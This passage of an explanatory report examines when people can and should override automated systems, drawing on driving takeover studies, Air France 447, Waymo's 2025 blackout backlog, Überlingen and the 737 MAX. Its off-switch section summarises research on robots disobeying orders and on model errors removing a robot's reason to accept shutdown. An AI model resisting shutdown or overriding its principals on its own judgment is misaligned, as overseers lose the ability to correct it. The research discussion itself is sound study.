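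On this account, being able to intervene is neither sufficient nor always necessary for meaningful human control. A supervisor who approves alerts all day without understanding them has a veto but little meaningful control. Auto GCAS, by contrast, can pull an F-16 away from the ground while its pilot is unconscious and still do what the pilot would want, because its designers accounted for the pilot's reasons for diving as well as for surviving.

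The tracking condition is hard to turn into a test, partly because people's reasons conflict. A passenger may want the car to keep going while a firefighter wants it out of the street. A designer who is absent during the emergency can satisfy the tracing condition, but this gives no one more time to respond. The account is more useful for judging a whole organisation than for checking whether one pilot can intervene, so a designer needs a test for each.

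### The time budget

For the individual, the stages of the response must fit into the time that the emergency allows:

Time to notice + time to understand + time to choose + time to act ≤ time available

The time available to override ends when the last effective action becomes impossible, which is usually well before the accident. Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h, or 36 metres per second, and a barrier closes its lane 300 metres ahead. The car would reach the barrier in 8.3 seconds. But it needs 109 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, so the driver must start braking within 191 metres, or 5.3 seconds.

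Suppose the driver takes 1 second to notice the alarm, 3 to look up and understand the scene, 1 to choose between braking and changing lanes, and 1.5 to reach the pedal and press it. That adds up to 6.5 seconds, and although the driver has done nothing unreasonable, the car still hits the barrier at about 80 km/h.

Most of the evidence on how long people take to override comes from driving simulators. The simulated car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game. An alarm then signals the participant to take over, perhaps because a broken-down car is blocking the lane, and researchers measure the time until the first deliberate steering or braking. In 2013, Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds. Drivers with the shorter warning decided sooner, but their responses were generally worse.

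Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from an automated car in 2019. Drivers took about 2.7 seconds on average, although the averages in individual experiments ranged from under a second to almost 20. They took longer if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road. They were quicker when the situation was urgent and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. That last finding suggests that the experiments underestimate how long drivers would take in a real emergency, which seldom follows a rehearsal.

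Timing a takeover by the first movement of the wheel also underestimates how long drivers need to regain steady control. In a 2014 study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation handed back control. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reported takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds for drivers under no time pressure. A designer has to plan for the slow end of that range. If the system allows ten seconds and one driver in 100 needs longer, a fleet that requests a million takeovers a year will have 10,000 late ones.

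### Ten seconds or thirty minutes

UN Regulation 157 applies to cars that keep their lane and their distance on motorways while the driver does something else. It originally limited them to 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. When the driver has to take over again, the car issues a "transition demand". If the driver does not respond, the car slows to a standstill in a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally starts no sooner than ten seconds after the demand. In a severe failure, the manoeuvre may start immediately.

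Ten seconds is much longer than the average takeover time in the experiments, but much shorter than the slowest. Under the regulation, the car must manage without a driver who responds too slowly, though stopping on a motorway can itself be dangerous. The car must also check that the driver is available by monitoring signs such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. These signs can show that the driver is awake, but not whether they know what the lorry in front is doing.

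The ten seconds are useful mainly for events that the car can predict, such as the end of the motorway. The original version of the regulation required the car's sensors to have a forward range of at least 46 metres, which the car would cover in 2.8 seconds at 60 km/h. If an obstacle appeared at that range, the driver would have too little time to help, so the regulation requires the car to make emergency manoeuvres itself.

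The nuclear industry gives people much more time. Designers in Britain and Germany generally have to show that automatic systems can keep a reactor safe for about the first 30 minutes of an accident without operator action. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls this interval the grace period and gives typical lengths of 20 minutes to 12 hours. Operators may act earlier, but designers don't count the benefit of those actions in the safety analysis.

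This is stricter than the FAA's method, which assumes that a crew will respond correctly if the warning is recognisable and the workload reasonable. It suits a reactor because control rods can shut down the chain reaction in seconds, and pumps and tanks of water can then carry away the remaining heat. Few machines that move have comparable safeguards. The crew of a stalled airliner may have a minute or two to respond, and the driver of a car has only a few seconds.

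### Why automation makes takeover harder

People who supervise automation also start from a worse position than those who do the work themselves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which drew mostly on factories and power plants. She observed that designers automate a task because they think people are unreliable, then leave people the parts the designers couldn't automate, which are often the hardest.

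Skill fades without practice, so an operator who seldom controls a plant by hand will do it badly when the automation fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An operator who does pay attention may still lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge noted that operators in some plants arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an emergency takeover leaves no time for this.

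Her final irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. Simulators help, but she pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault. A crew that practises engine failures every six months can still have no practice at handling an emergency nobody foresaw.

Air France flight 447 shows how these problems combine. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic at night at 35,000 feet, with two copilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked its airspeed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

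The copilots noticed the disconnection immediately, and the controls worked throughout. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute. But the BEA, the French accident investigator, concluded in 2012 that the crew never identified the stall, even though a warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The warning was also misleading, because it stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected it, and came back when the pilot later correctly lowered the nose.

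The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. He was rested and experienced, but he had to work out from the instruments what his colleagues had been doing, and he did not do so in time. Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in similar aircraft and kept control, so the handover did not make the crash inevitable. This crew might have solved the problem if they had understood it. When the controls still work, failure to understand the problem is probably the most common reason a takeover fails.

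### One pilot flying while the other sleeps

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot handle the cruise alone on long flights while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The study, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), drew on interviews, a large survey and two sets of simulator experiments.

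A sleeping pilot has to wake up before overriding the machine, and earlier research suggests allowing up to 35 minutes for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The whole emergency on flight 447 lasted less than five minutes. European guidance already allows pilots to nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, after which they should wait another 20 minutes before taking control. The proposed solo segments would last 120 to 150 minutes, so the waking pilot would have missed more of the flight than after a cockpit nap.

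In the study's A320 simulator experiments, crews whose rest ended early showed no measurable loss of performance from sleep inertia, although few pilots took part. They did report difficulty working as a crew again. The researchers had given them no procedure for briefing the pilot who had just woken, so a good one might help. According to EASA, a separate set of experiments in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024 covered both normal flight and failures. Rutten and colleagues report that most participants in the failure experiments found it hard to keep to the recovery period. Several called a fixed period artificial, and pilots thought it especially unrealistic if the person waking up was the captain.

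A pilot who breaks the rule to help immediately may be groggy, but waiting leaves a colleague to handle the emergency alone. Manufacturers say new cockpit systems would ease the problem, but they gave the researchers no details of the ones meant to support the briefings, so the researchers could not estimate how well those would work.

*EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (AIN, 2025) quotes the study's conclusion that, with current cockpits, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This does not show that the proposal is unsafe. FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and has an interest in keeping two pilots in the cockpit, said the finding could not be clearer. But the sentence the association quoted includes the word "currently", and EASA says more research and new technology could change the conclusion.

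### Remote oversight in the San Francisco blackout

Remote oversight, in which a person elsewhere steps in when a machine raises an alert, avoids some of these difficulties. The remote agents are awake and handle requests all day, and they don't have to spot the trouble themselves as long as the machine detects that it needs help. But they depend on a data link, and each of them serves many machines.

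When a Waymo robotaxi is unsure how to proceed, it contacts an agent, who can advise on the safest action but does not drive the car, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some requests are to confirm a choice the car has already made. While the car waits for an answer, it is no longer a deciding system, because it will not act without a person's approval.

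On 20 December 2025, the day of the King Air landing, a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send an agent a request to confirm that it is safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting.

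On 9 January, Waymo's representative refused to tell state officials how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to go on without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

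The timeline below combines the company's account, the city's records and the mayor's text messages, which Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) describes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo's cars detect the first dark traffic lights |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the burning substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests rise well above their usual volume and answers slow down |
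| 5:14 p.m. | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, which a stalled Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire engine |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest volume of reports about the cars |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive replies that all the reported locations are clear |

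The 7,000 crossings are weaker evidence than they look. A car that waited 20 minutes for an answer and then crossed would presumably count as a success, and it would also be among the 96% of stops that ended without a retrieval. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted, and it points out that some of the 1,593 stops had other causes, such as congestion. Nobody outside the company can therefore work out how often a dark signal led to a long wait.

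The city's figures are also incomplete. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and thinks the true number was higher because its staff were too busy with more urgent work to report every incident. In seven of the incidents, Waymo cars blocked buses or trams, delaying one bus or tram by 41 minutes. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts at least 63 cases in which someone had to retrieve a car by hand.

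People who wanted to override the cars from outside also had to wait. City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that Waymo apologised at a city hearing in March and attributed the slow answers to the same surge that had delayed the cars' requests.

### The critics' explanations

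Waymo's explanation of a backlog suggests a shortage of human attention, though several experts had at first suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network and left the cars unable to reach anyone. Koopman, the safety researcher, told Fortune that he saw an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began to have trouble.

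Waymo called the event a novel challenge. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, disagreed, telling Axios that California "loses power all the time". Both descriptions are partly right. The cars mostly recognised dark traffic lights and were designed to follow the rule for them, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs would have flagged little. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages. It had not prepared for hundreds of cars needing the same help on the same evening.

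Caution made sense for each car separately, because crossing a junction was risky, but the cars did not respond to the ambulance crew's need for the street. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's terms, the system tracked one set of human reasons and missed another that had become more important.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Smith objects to treating a stop in a live traffic lane as a fallback. He argues that a car that pauses where a human driver would not still depends on a person, and should have a lower automation level than Waymo claims. He also suspects that companies have poor systems for sorting and assigning requests when there are too many. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who approved one car's crossing might not have helped until somebody moved the car in front. If the network had also failed, no agent could have helped.

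### How one emergency overwhelms the agents

An invented example shows how quickly this kind of oversight breaks down. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 30 agents, and each request takes an agent one minute. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every ten hours of driving, so the agents receive fewer than two requests a minute and could handle 30. If the requests are independent, even ten agents would all be busy at once only about 0.001% of the time. A manager might well conclude from these figures that 30 agents were more than the company needed.

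Now a blackout darkens the traffic lights, and each car needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. At first about 100 cars a minute ask for help and 30 get an answer, so the queue grows by about 70 cars a minute. It levels off only because cars that are standing still make no new requests. From then on, the agents release 30 cars a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets a turn every

1,000 / 30 ≈ 33 minutes

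The car spends 10 of those 33 minutes driving and one with an agent, which leaves about 22 in the queue. Since 30 cars set off each minute and each drives for 10 minutes, 300 are moving at any time and the other 700 are standing still.

The blackout has made each car's requests 60 times as frequent. The agents had 18 times the capacity they normally needed, but in the blackout they have about a third of what they need, since it would take around 91 of them to keep up. Some remedies work much better than others:

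| Change | Wait in the queue | Cars standing still |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 minutes | 700 |
| Double the agents to 60 | 6 minutes | 400 |
| Take half the cars off the road | 6 minutes | 200 |
| Cars ask after 40 minutes of driving instead of 10 | Almost none | About 25 |

Doubling the staff still leaves 400 cars in the street, and a company cannot hire and train 30 people during a blackout. Withdrawing half the fleet shortens the wait just as much and leaves fewer cars to block the street, which supports Koopman's view that Waymo should have suspended its service earlier. Reducing the number of requests is the most effective remedy, but it means letting cars cross more junctions without confirmation. If the confirmations prevent crashes, some of those crashes would happen. Whether a person improves a machine's decisions is a separate question from whether the person can respond in time.

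The order in which agents answer requests also matters. In the example, if they take requests strictly in turn, a car blocking a fire station waits 22 minutes behind cars that are blocking nobody. The example leaves out cars that obstruct one another, which would make the delays worse, but it is also far more severe than the events in San Francisco, where cars averaged about two long stops each over 11 hours. Nobody outside Waymo can run the calculation with real numbers, because the company declined at the March hearing to give its ratio of agents to cars.

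Staffing based on ordinary days depends on cars needing human help independently of one another, just as redundant equipment depends on parts failing independently. An earthquake or a blackout can make every car need help at the same time.

### After the blackout

Waymo's remedies mostly match the bottom rows of the table. It told the commission that a sudden rise in requests about dark signals now triggers an internal alert, so staff can respond earlier. It can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests. At the March hearing, it said it was creating a way to prioritize urgent problems. These changes are sensible, but the company also maintained that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking to address.

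Outside experts wanted proof that the changes would work on a larger scale. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman and Cummings said that companies should meet extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size, to show they can handle large failures. The city asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and for joint exercises to test them.

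California's regulators do not appear to have published a finding on the blackout. In August 2026, staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved a large expansion of Waymo's service. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that San Diego's transit agency had protested, citing the blackout. Staff ruled that the agency's arguments were outside the scope of their review, and that safe operation on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles. They did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions, and found its answer "responsive". That word describes the completeness of the paperwork, since the staff did not report testing whether the procedures would work in another blackout.

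The commission's wider rulemaking has so far dealt with other subjects. Baker's proposal in *Track 1A Decision* (2026) covers permits, airports, disclosure of operating areas and purpose-built vehicles. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reports that the commission unanimously adopted a decision on those subjects in December.

Under other new rules, companies must keep an emergency telephone line for first responders and fit each driverless car with a voice link to a remote operator from July 2026, according to the California Legislature. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that local officials will also be able to close areas to the cars electronically during emergencies. Events on the night of the blackout suggest that better communication is not enough on its own. When a building caught fire near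 Grant Avenue, the city told driverless-car companies to avoid the area at 5:32 p.m. and again at 5:37. At 5:43 a Waymo car was blocking the avenue completely, and ten minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold.

Later disruptions have given Waymo some practice. Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that its cars made severe traffic worse on Independence Day, and that the mayor contacted the state about it. When heavy rain flooded streets in November, Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026) in The Machine Record, an online register of incidents. At least two cars still got into trouble, one of which blocked traffic at a flooded junction. Waymo had hours to withdraw its cars because the storm was forecast, but it would have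 no such warning of an earthquake.

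## Who should prevail when person and machine disagree

Someone with enough time, attention and control to override a machine may still be wrong to do so. In 2002, two aircraft collided after one crew followed an air traffic controller instead of a correct instruction from its collision-avoidance computer. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after their crews tried and failed to counteract software that was acting on a false sensor reading. The collision led regulators to give pilots less discretion, while the two crashes led Boeing to give them more control.

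### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev carrying 69 people to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was handling both while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert, and a telephone fault was delaying his work on a third aircraft. The German accident investigators' *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (BFU, 2004) finds that he noticed the conflict too late.

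Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller began telling the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as the Tupolev's crew started down, TCAS instructed them to climb and the Boeing to descend. A copilot with no assigned role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. The pilot in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and told them that the other aircraft was to their right, when it was to their left. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and reported this by radio, but the controller missed the message. Both aircraft descended until they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

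The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Either plan could have worked if both crews had followed it. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

The rules were also unclear. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvring against a TCAS advisory, but elsewhere it called air traffic control the basic system for avoiding collisions. International procedures let pilots use their "best judgement and full authority". The BFU argued that TCAS could not work if pilots had this much freedom, because a pilot has no better basis for the decision than the computer does.

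Pilots had already made the same mistake in January 2001, when a Boeing 747 over Japan followed a controller's instruction to descend against a TCAS advisory to climb. The crews avoided a collision at the last moment, but violent manoeuvres injured 100 people. ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003) describes how the report on that incident, published 11 days after Überlingen, led the organisation to review its rules. Under the revised procedures, an advisory takes priority over a controller's instruction, and pilots must not manoeuvre against it. Stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings take priority over TCAS (ICAO, 2003).

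Engineers also changed the software. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advisories if a crew disobeyed, but not while the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other in height. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, reports eight more such cases in European airspace in the five years after Überlingen. Version 7.1 checks whether each aircraft is following its advisory and can reverse the advisory for the crew that is obeying. Europe required it on all larger civil aircraft from December 2015. The new rules require pilots to obey, but the new software no longer relies on them doing so.

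Pilots still often fail to comply. In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski report on radar data from nine million flight hours. Crews followed only 38% of advisories. In 58% of cases, they flew in the opposite direction or failed to follow the advisory, which can include climbing or descending too slowly. Compliance was much better 12 seconds after the advisory, so some of these crews were responding slowly rather than deliberately disobeying.

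### MCAS and the 737 MAX

Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX to meet certification requirements. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The original design used one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The Indonesian investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019) finds that MCAS took its data from a single sensor, which was faulty, and that Boeing had not told the crew about MCAS. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft dived.

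A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight, switched off the motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. Override was possible, but it depended on recognising which of several alarming symptoms mattered. The Indonesian report, as quoted by The Independent, says the lack of information about MCAS in manuals and training made this difficult.

Pilots had more information by 10 March 2019, when an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The crew switched off the stabiliser motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the stabiliser by hand. They apparently switched the motor back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

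Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have recovered. The Ethiopian report named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause and called its activation "unrecoverable", according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB replied that the crew could have regained control by following existing procedures, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*. The French investigators accepted the findings about MCAS but wanted a better analysis of the crew's performance (BEA, 2023). Both objections may be fair, since a procedure can work in principle and still be too difficult for a crew dealing with several alarms at once.

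On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column interrupted automatic nose-down trim, but Boeing disabled that protection for MCAS on the 737 MAX. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and act only if they agree. It now activates only once per event, and Boeing says pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column.

### When override helps

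The two responses are consistent if the right to override depends on who is more likely to be correct. Suppose a machine chooses the wrong action in a fraction q of emergencies. When it is wrong, a person repairs the mistake with probability r. When it is right, the person spoils the action with probability s. If an unrepaired mistake and a spoiled action are equally costly, allowing override reduces harm only when

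q × r > (1 − q) × s

The left side is the chance that the machine is wrong and the person corrects it, and the right side is the chance that the machine is right and the person overrides it with a wrong decision.

In this example, a person repairs 60% of the machine's mistakes and wrongly intervenes in 5% of its correct actions. If the machine errs in 5% of emergencies, the person repairs a mistake in 3% of all emergencies and wrongly intervenes in 4.75%, so override does harm. If the machine errs in 10%, the figures are 6% and 4.5%, and override helps. The break-even error rate is s / (r + s), or about 7.7%, where r is the repair rate and s is the rate of wrongful intervention. The table applies the same rates to 1,000 emergencies.

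| Machine's error rate | Bad outcomes without override | Mistakes repaired | Correct actions spoiled | Bad outcomes with override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 60 | 45 | 85 |
| 5% | 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 67.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 49.5 | 53.5 |

The better the machine, the more careful the person has to be. If a machine errs once in 1,000 emergencies and a person corrects 60% of its mistakes, human override reduces total errors only if the person spoils fewer than about one in 1,700 of the machine's correct actions. By the rule of three, confirming that would take about 5,000 staged emergencies in which the machine was right and nobody wrongly intervened.

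The person's ability to tell good actions from bad ones matters most. If r and s are equal, interventions are unrelated to whether the machine is right, and override helps only if the machine is wrong more than half the time. In its argument about TCAS, the BFU in effect claims that r and s are nearly equal for pilots. They cannot see the other crew's advisory, and at night they can easily misjudge another aircraft's height.

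The radar study gives a rough idea of s for TCAS. FlightGlobal reports that opposite reactions reached 22% for instructions to climb or descend. If every such reaction spoiled a correct advisory and pilots repaired 60% of the wrong ones, TCAS would have to be wrong more than a quarter of the time to justify letting pilots choose. This calculation overstates the harm from opposite reactions, because TCAS also issues advisories to aircraft that would have passed safely anyway. EUROCONTROL's researchers said their study was not well suited to measuring the effect on safety.

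Airliners seldom reach the nose-high attitude that MCAS was designed for, but a broken sensor could trigger it on any flight. An activation was therefore quite likely to be a mistake, and a pilot who knew this would have had good reason to switch the system off.

One kind of mistake may also do more harm than the other. Suppose wrongly stopping a robotaxi does only a tenth as much harm as leaving its mistake uncorrected. The right side of the condition then shrinks to a tenth of its value, and the break-even error rate falls from 7.7% to 0.8%. This is a good reason to give passengers a stop button even if they will often misuse it. The same reasoning does not apply to an aircraft in flight, where a wrongful intervention can be as deadly as the machine's own mistake.

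All these rates are least certain in unfamiliar emergencies. Developers can measure them in simulators for engine failures that crews have practised, but an unfamiliar emergency may make both the machine and the person less reliable. Suppose the machine's error rate rises to 30%. If the person still corrects 60% of its mistakes and spoils 5% of its correct actions, override helps a great deal, fixing a mistake in 18% of cases and introducing one in 3.5%. If the person is confused, and corrects only 20% of mistakes while spoiling 20% of correct actions, override does harm, fixing a mistake in 6% of cases and introducing one in 14%. So a developer cannot justify human override in unfamiliar emergencies just by showing that the machine is less reliable in them.

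### Hard limits, soft limits and actions that must finish

Designers usually have to decide who prevails before they know any of these rates. Aircraft manufacturers have made different choices for flight-envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within safe limits of speed, angle and load.

| Arrangement | Who prevails | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Airbus hard limits | The computer, while its data seem valid | False data that the computer accepts |
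| Boeing soft limits | The pilot, by pushing or pulling harder | A confused pilot who pushes through a correct limit |
| Reactor protection | The protection system, until its action is complete | An action that makes the accident worse |

On Airbus airliners since the A320, the computers normally stop the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees or exceeding 2.5 g, however far the pilot moves the stick. They also prevent a stall. A pilot about to hit a hill can therefore pull back fully without having to judge where the limits are. The captain of US Airways flight 1549 benefited from this protection as he glided towards the Hudson, although the NTSB found that the software also weakened his last commands to raise the nose.

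A hard limit stops pilots from overriding the flight computers, whether the computers are right or wrong. In 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent the computers false data about the angle of the wing to the airflow. The computers twice pushed the nose down in cruise, injuring more than 100 people. The first time, the aircraft did not immediately respond when the captain pulled back on the stick. Airbus computers drop most of the limits when they detect unreliable data, but the crew may badly need that protection at that moment. Air France 447 had lost its stall protection this way before its copilot stalled the aircraft.

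On the Boeing 777 and 787, the controls become harder to move as the aircraft approaches a limit. Beyond 35 degrees of bank, for instance, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can overcome it. The hope is that a startled pilot will yield while one with a good reason will keep pushing, which would reduce mistaken overrides more than justified ones. But a frightened pilot may also push hard, so force on the wheel is weak evidence of good judgement.

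IEEE Standard 603, which American nuclear regulations adopt, requires a safety system to finish its sequence of protective actions once the sequence has started. An operator must then deliberately return the system to normal. This suits a reactor because a needless shutdown costs money but seldom endangers anyone, while stopping halfway through a necessary one could be disastrous.

The standard still lets designers allow deliberate intervention, so it mainly prevents a flickering signal or a released switch from interrupting the sequence. It does not guarantee that operators will leave the equipment alone. At Three Mile Island in 1979, emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but operators cut back the flow because an instrument made the cooling system appear too full. About half the reactor core melted.

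A rule that protective actions must finish once started would be much more dangerous in an aircraft, where the correct manoeuvre can change within seconds. Version 7.1 of TCAS must be able to reverse its instructions, and a single button press cancels Garmin Autoland. Such a rule makes most sense when the protective action ends in a safe state and the alternative is to stop partway.

### The off-switch game

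In these examples, engineers decide whether a person can override the machine. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, examines when a machine that pursues a goal would have reason to allow a person to override it. In the paper's model, a robot can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to decide whether to switch it off. The person knows the action's value, U, but the robot has only an estimate of it.

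Switching off is worth zero. Acting immediately is worth the average of U, the action's value. If the person always judges correctly, waiting for their decision is worth the average of whichever is larger, U or zero, because the person allows good actions and stops bad ones. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting immediately or switching off, and it is better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good.

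Suppose an automated aircraft is deciding whether to divert for a sick passenger. It estimates a 70% chance that the people on board would value the diversion at +10 and a 30% chance that they would value it at −20. Diverting immediately is worth an average of 7 − 6 = 1. Asking first is worth an average of 7, because they would refuse the diversion in the bad case, which gives a value of 0 instead of −20. Asking would add no value if the aircraft were certain that the diversion was good.

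The result weakens when people make mistakes, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise. If the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, asking is worth 7 − 13e, which is better than acting immediately only if e is below 46%. If the aircraft is instead 95% sure that the diversion is good, acting is worth 8.5 and asking is worth 9.5 − 10.5e, so asking is better only if e is below 9.5%. This is the same condition for beneficial override, but with unequal losses.

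Smitha Milli and colleagues take the objection further in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). They compare a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants. If people sometimes give orders that work against their own preferences, the second robot can serve them better by occasionally disobeying. For example, it might learn from a hundred earlier orders that its owner cares about safety, and conclude that an order to drive faster in fog is a mistake.

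But this advantage depends on the robot having a good model of the person. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out something the person cared about could do worse than an obedient one. Ryan Carey showed in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that errors in a robot's model can remove its reason to accept being switched off. A certifier who relied on a machine's uncertainty to keep it obedient would therefore have to verify the model that produces the uncertainty, which may be harder than verifying a switch.

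The game also leaves out the cost of waiting, which can be decisive when a person has only seconds to respond. And it mainly models uncertainty about what people want, while in many emergencies everyone wants the same thing but disagrees about the facts. At Überlingen, everyone involved wanted to avoid a collision. The mathematics still applies to uncertainty about facts, but only if the person has information the machine lacks. The 737 MAX crews could feel their aircraft diving and see that their instruments disagreed. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could not detect that its data might be wrong, so it had no basis for deferring to the crews.

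### Who takes the blame

The right to override also affects who is held responsible afterwards. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb blame, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers. Two of her main examples are Three Mile Island and Air France 447, in which public accounts stressed operators' mistakes more than the confusing equipment that contributed to them.

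Überlingen partly fits her description. A man whose wife and children died in the collision killed the controller in 2004. Yet the BFU blamed the controller's company for tolerating night shifts with only one person working, and in 2007 a Swiss court convicted four other employees, including managers. People higher up in an organisation can also be held responsible if investigators look beyond the last person who made a mistake.

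One reply to Elish is that operators sometimes deserve much of the blame. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian while its safety driver was streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB found that the driver's inattention was the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber's poor safety culture. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors did not charge the company. She could have done the job properly, but Uber had designed it in a way that people are known to handle badly.

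Investigators can also blame the machine too much. The NTSB and the BEA complained that the Ethiopian report included too little about the crew. If investigators overlook how pilots responded, airlines may miss changes to training that would help in the next emergency.

Survey evidence supports Elish's worry about how people assign blame. In *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked participants to judge hypothetical crashes. When both the human driver and the car had erred, participants blamed the driver more. A manufacturer might therefore benefit from keeping a person nominally in charge even if that person makes the system no safer.

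Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that agencies should have to show that human oversight works before they rely on it to justify using an algorithm. Under this rule, the developer of an emergency system would have to measure how often human supervisors correct the system's mistakes and how often they override its correct actions, including in emergencies they have not practised.

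## What current rules require of systems that decide

Regulators have started to write rules for machines that decide without waiting for a person, but few are binding yet. The rules differ on what a developer must show about unforeseen situations, who must be able to intervene, and what happens after approval.

### Which rules are in force

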